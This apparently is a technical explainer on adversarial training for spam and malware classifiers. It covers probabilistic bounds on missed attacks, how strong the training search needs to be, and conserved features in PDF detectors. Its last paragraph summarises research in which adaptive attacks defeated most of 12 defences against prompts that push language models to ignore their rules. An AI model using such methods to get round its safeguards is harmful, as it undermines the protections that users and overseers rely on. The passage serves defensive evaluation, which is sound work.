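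The guarantee can also fail in a convex problem if the attacks come from a random rule. *Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (Pokutta and Xu, 2017) gives a counterexample to a randomised version of Ben-Tal and colleagues' method. In filter terms, the possible messages include (1,1) and (−1,−1), and every message must score at least 1. No weights can achieve this, because the two scores always add up to zero.

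In each round of the randomised method, a rule draws one message at random and the trainer then picks the best permitted weights for it. These weights always give that message a score of at least 1, so every round appears to succeed. But the average of the weights always gives some message a score of −0.2 or lower, while weights of (0,0) would give every message 0. The published theorem implied that the average would nearly satisfy the requirement for all messages, but it assumed that the trainer's choice doesn't depend on the current random draw, and here it does. Deterministic rules, such as the gradient steps in the previous section, don't have this problem.

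### How many attacks random restarts miss

Most classifiers outside these special cases leave the trainer with a search whose chance of success can only be estimated. Li and colleagues give a bound for RAD, their retraining loop, when its search uses random restarts. Let B be the number of malicious messages, q the probability that the search returns a suboptimal attack on any one of them, and p the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. With probability at least 1 − p, the lowest number of errors that any classifier can achieve under attack, plus the penalty on its weights, is at most RAD's final training loss plus:

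B·q + ½·[√(ln²(1/p) + 8Bq·ln(1/p)) + ln(1/p)]

B·q is the expected number of misses, and the rest allows for bad luck. For 1,000 malicious messages and 95% confidence, the formula gives:

| Miss rate | Expected misses | Errors to add to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.4 |
| 1% | 10 | 19.4 |
| 5% | 50 | 68.9 |

The basic bound for RAD requires the training data to contain the attacker's best response to the final classifier on every message. Where the search misses that response, the classifier may make an error that the training loss doesn't include. Each miss adds at most one error, and the proof caps the number of misses with a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent random events exceeds its average. The result bounds the number of errors rather than the hinge loss because a single missed attack can add any amount to the hinge loss.

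The formula is somewhat cautious. It allows for 19.4 misses, but if misses are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, there is a 95% chance of 15 or fewer.

But misses are unlikely to be independent, because similar messages tend to have similar attacks. Suppose the 1,000 messages form ten groups of 100, and for each group the search misses the best attack on either every message or none. If it misses each group with probability 1%, the expected number of misses is still 10. But the chance of at least 100 misses is 9.6%, so the number of misses exceeds the limit of 19.4 almost twice as often as it should.

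More seriously, the miss rate may not apply to the classifier that training returns. Li and Vorobeychik acknowledge that restarts can take exponentially long to find the best attack, so the bound depends on the low miss rates measured in their tests. The search may miss the best attack much more often on a classifier that training has adapted to it than on the one where the rate was measured.

Even without any adaptation, the stopping rule selects for misses. Suppose that for some message, the classifier in each round is safe with probability 10%, and that when it isn't, the search misses the attack 5% of the time. The search then finds nothing with probability 0.10 + 0.90·0.05 = 0.145, and in 0.045/0.145, or 31%, of those cases an attack exists.

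The trainer should therefore measure the miss rate again on the final classifier. If an exact solver can handle a small sample of messages, the trainer can compare the search's results directly with the solver's. Otherwise, the trainer can rerun the search with perhaps 50 times as many restarts and count how often it improves on the original result. This gives only a minimum for the miss rate, since it leaves out attacks that the search can't find with any number of restarts.

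Using two different searches can give a better estimate of how many messages are vulnerable. Suppose one finds successful attacks on 80 messages, the other on 60, and 48 messages are in both groups. The second search succeeded on 48 of the first search's 80 messages, or 60%. If it has the same success rate on all vulnerable messages, there are about 60/0.6 = 100 of them. Together the searches found 92, so they both missed about eight. If both searches tend to fail on the same messages, the real number is higher.

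### How strong the training search has to be

A strong search isn't equally useful throughout training. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, studied neural networks and measured how close each attack was to a point where small changes could no longer raise the loss. For an attacker who can move each feature by up to ε, their measure is:

ε‖g‖₁ − g·(x′ − x)

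Here g is the gradient of the loss at the attack x′, and x is the original input. Suppose g = (2, −1) and ε = 0.3. If the attack raises only the first feature, by 0.3, the measure is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If it also lowers the second feature by 0.3, the measure is zero.

They found that using attacks close to this point late in training made networks more robust. Early on, such attacks were unnecessary and could leave the final network less robust, so they recommend starting with weak attacks and strengthening them gradually. This agrees with the advice in constraint generation to run searches that take little compute first.

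If the loss is linear in the attack, the measure equals the shortfall η. For a neural network, it does not show whether better attacks exist elsewhere. It is zero at every local maximum and wherever the gradient vanishes, so gradient masking can give a poor attack the same value as the best one.

A search can also be strong but cover the wrong set of attacks. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2019) trained detectors of malicious PDF files against attacks that changed the features directly. They tested the detectors against programs that edited real files while keeping them malicious. Training on feature changes had limited effect for detectors based on a file's structure but worked well for those based on its content.

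They identified conserved features, which an attacker cannot change without breaking the malicious function, and prevented the training search from changing them. This made both kinds of detector more robust. A search that is allowed to change these features produces files that no attacker could use, and training on those files teaches the detector to ignore some of its most reliable evidence.

Training a detector against a program that edits real files can leave it vulnerable to other attackers, even if the program models one attacker exactly. Tong and colleagues found that detectors trained against one particular editing program were less robust to others, whereas detectors trained on feature changes resisted a range of file-editing attacks.

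Li and colleagues' tests of RAD with a wrong attacker model are more encouraging, though less demanding. In the test from the previous section, RAD was trained against the exponential cost function and performed well against attackers with a quadratic cost. But these attackers were easy to defend against even when RAD had the right model, so they were a weak test of the wrong one. Li and colleagues also tested attackers who could swap words for substitutes at no cost, a kind of evasion that the training search did not model. Li and Vorobeychik conclude from their later experiments that RAD is considerably robust to several such errors in the attacker model.

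In the test with human spammers, Li and colleagues used a model of how people had rewritten emails as RAD's attack search. This search is much weaker than the automated one, but retraining on its attacks still made the filter more robust to the messages people had submitted. A weak search that imitates human attackers may be enough if the filter will only face people of similar skill, but it gives no protection against someone who automates the attacks.

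Recent work on language models suggests that a weak attack search can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against prompts that try to make a model ignore its rules or its user's instructions. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and searched much harder, using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. A trainer who relied on the original evaluations to decide when to stop would have stopped while a stronger search could still find successful attacks most of the time.
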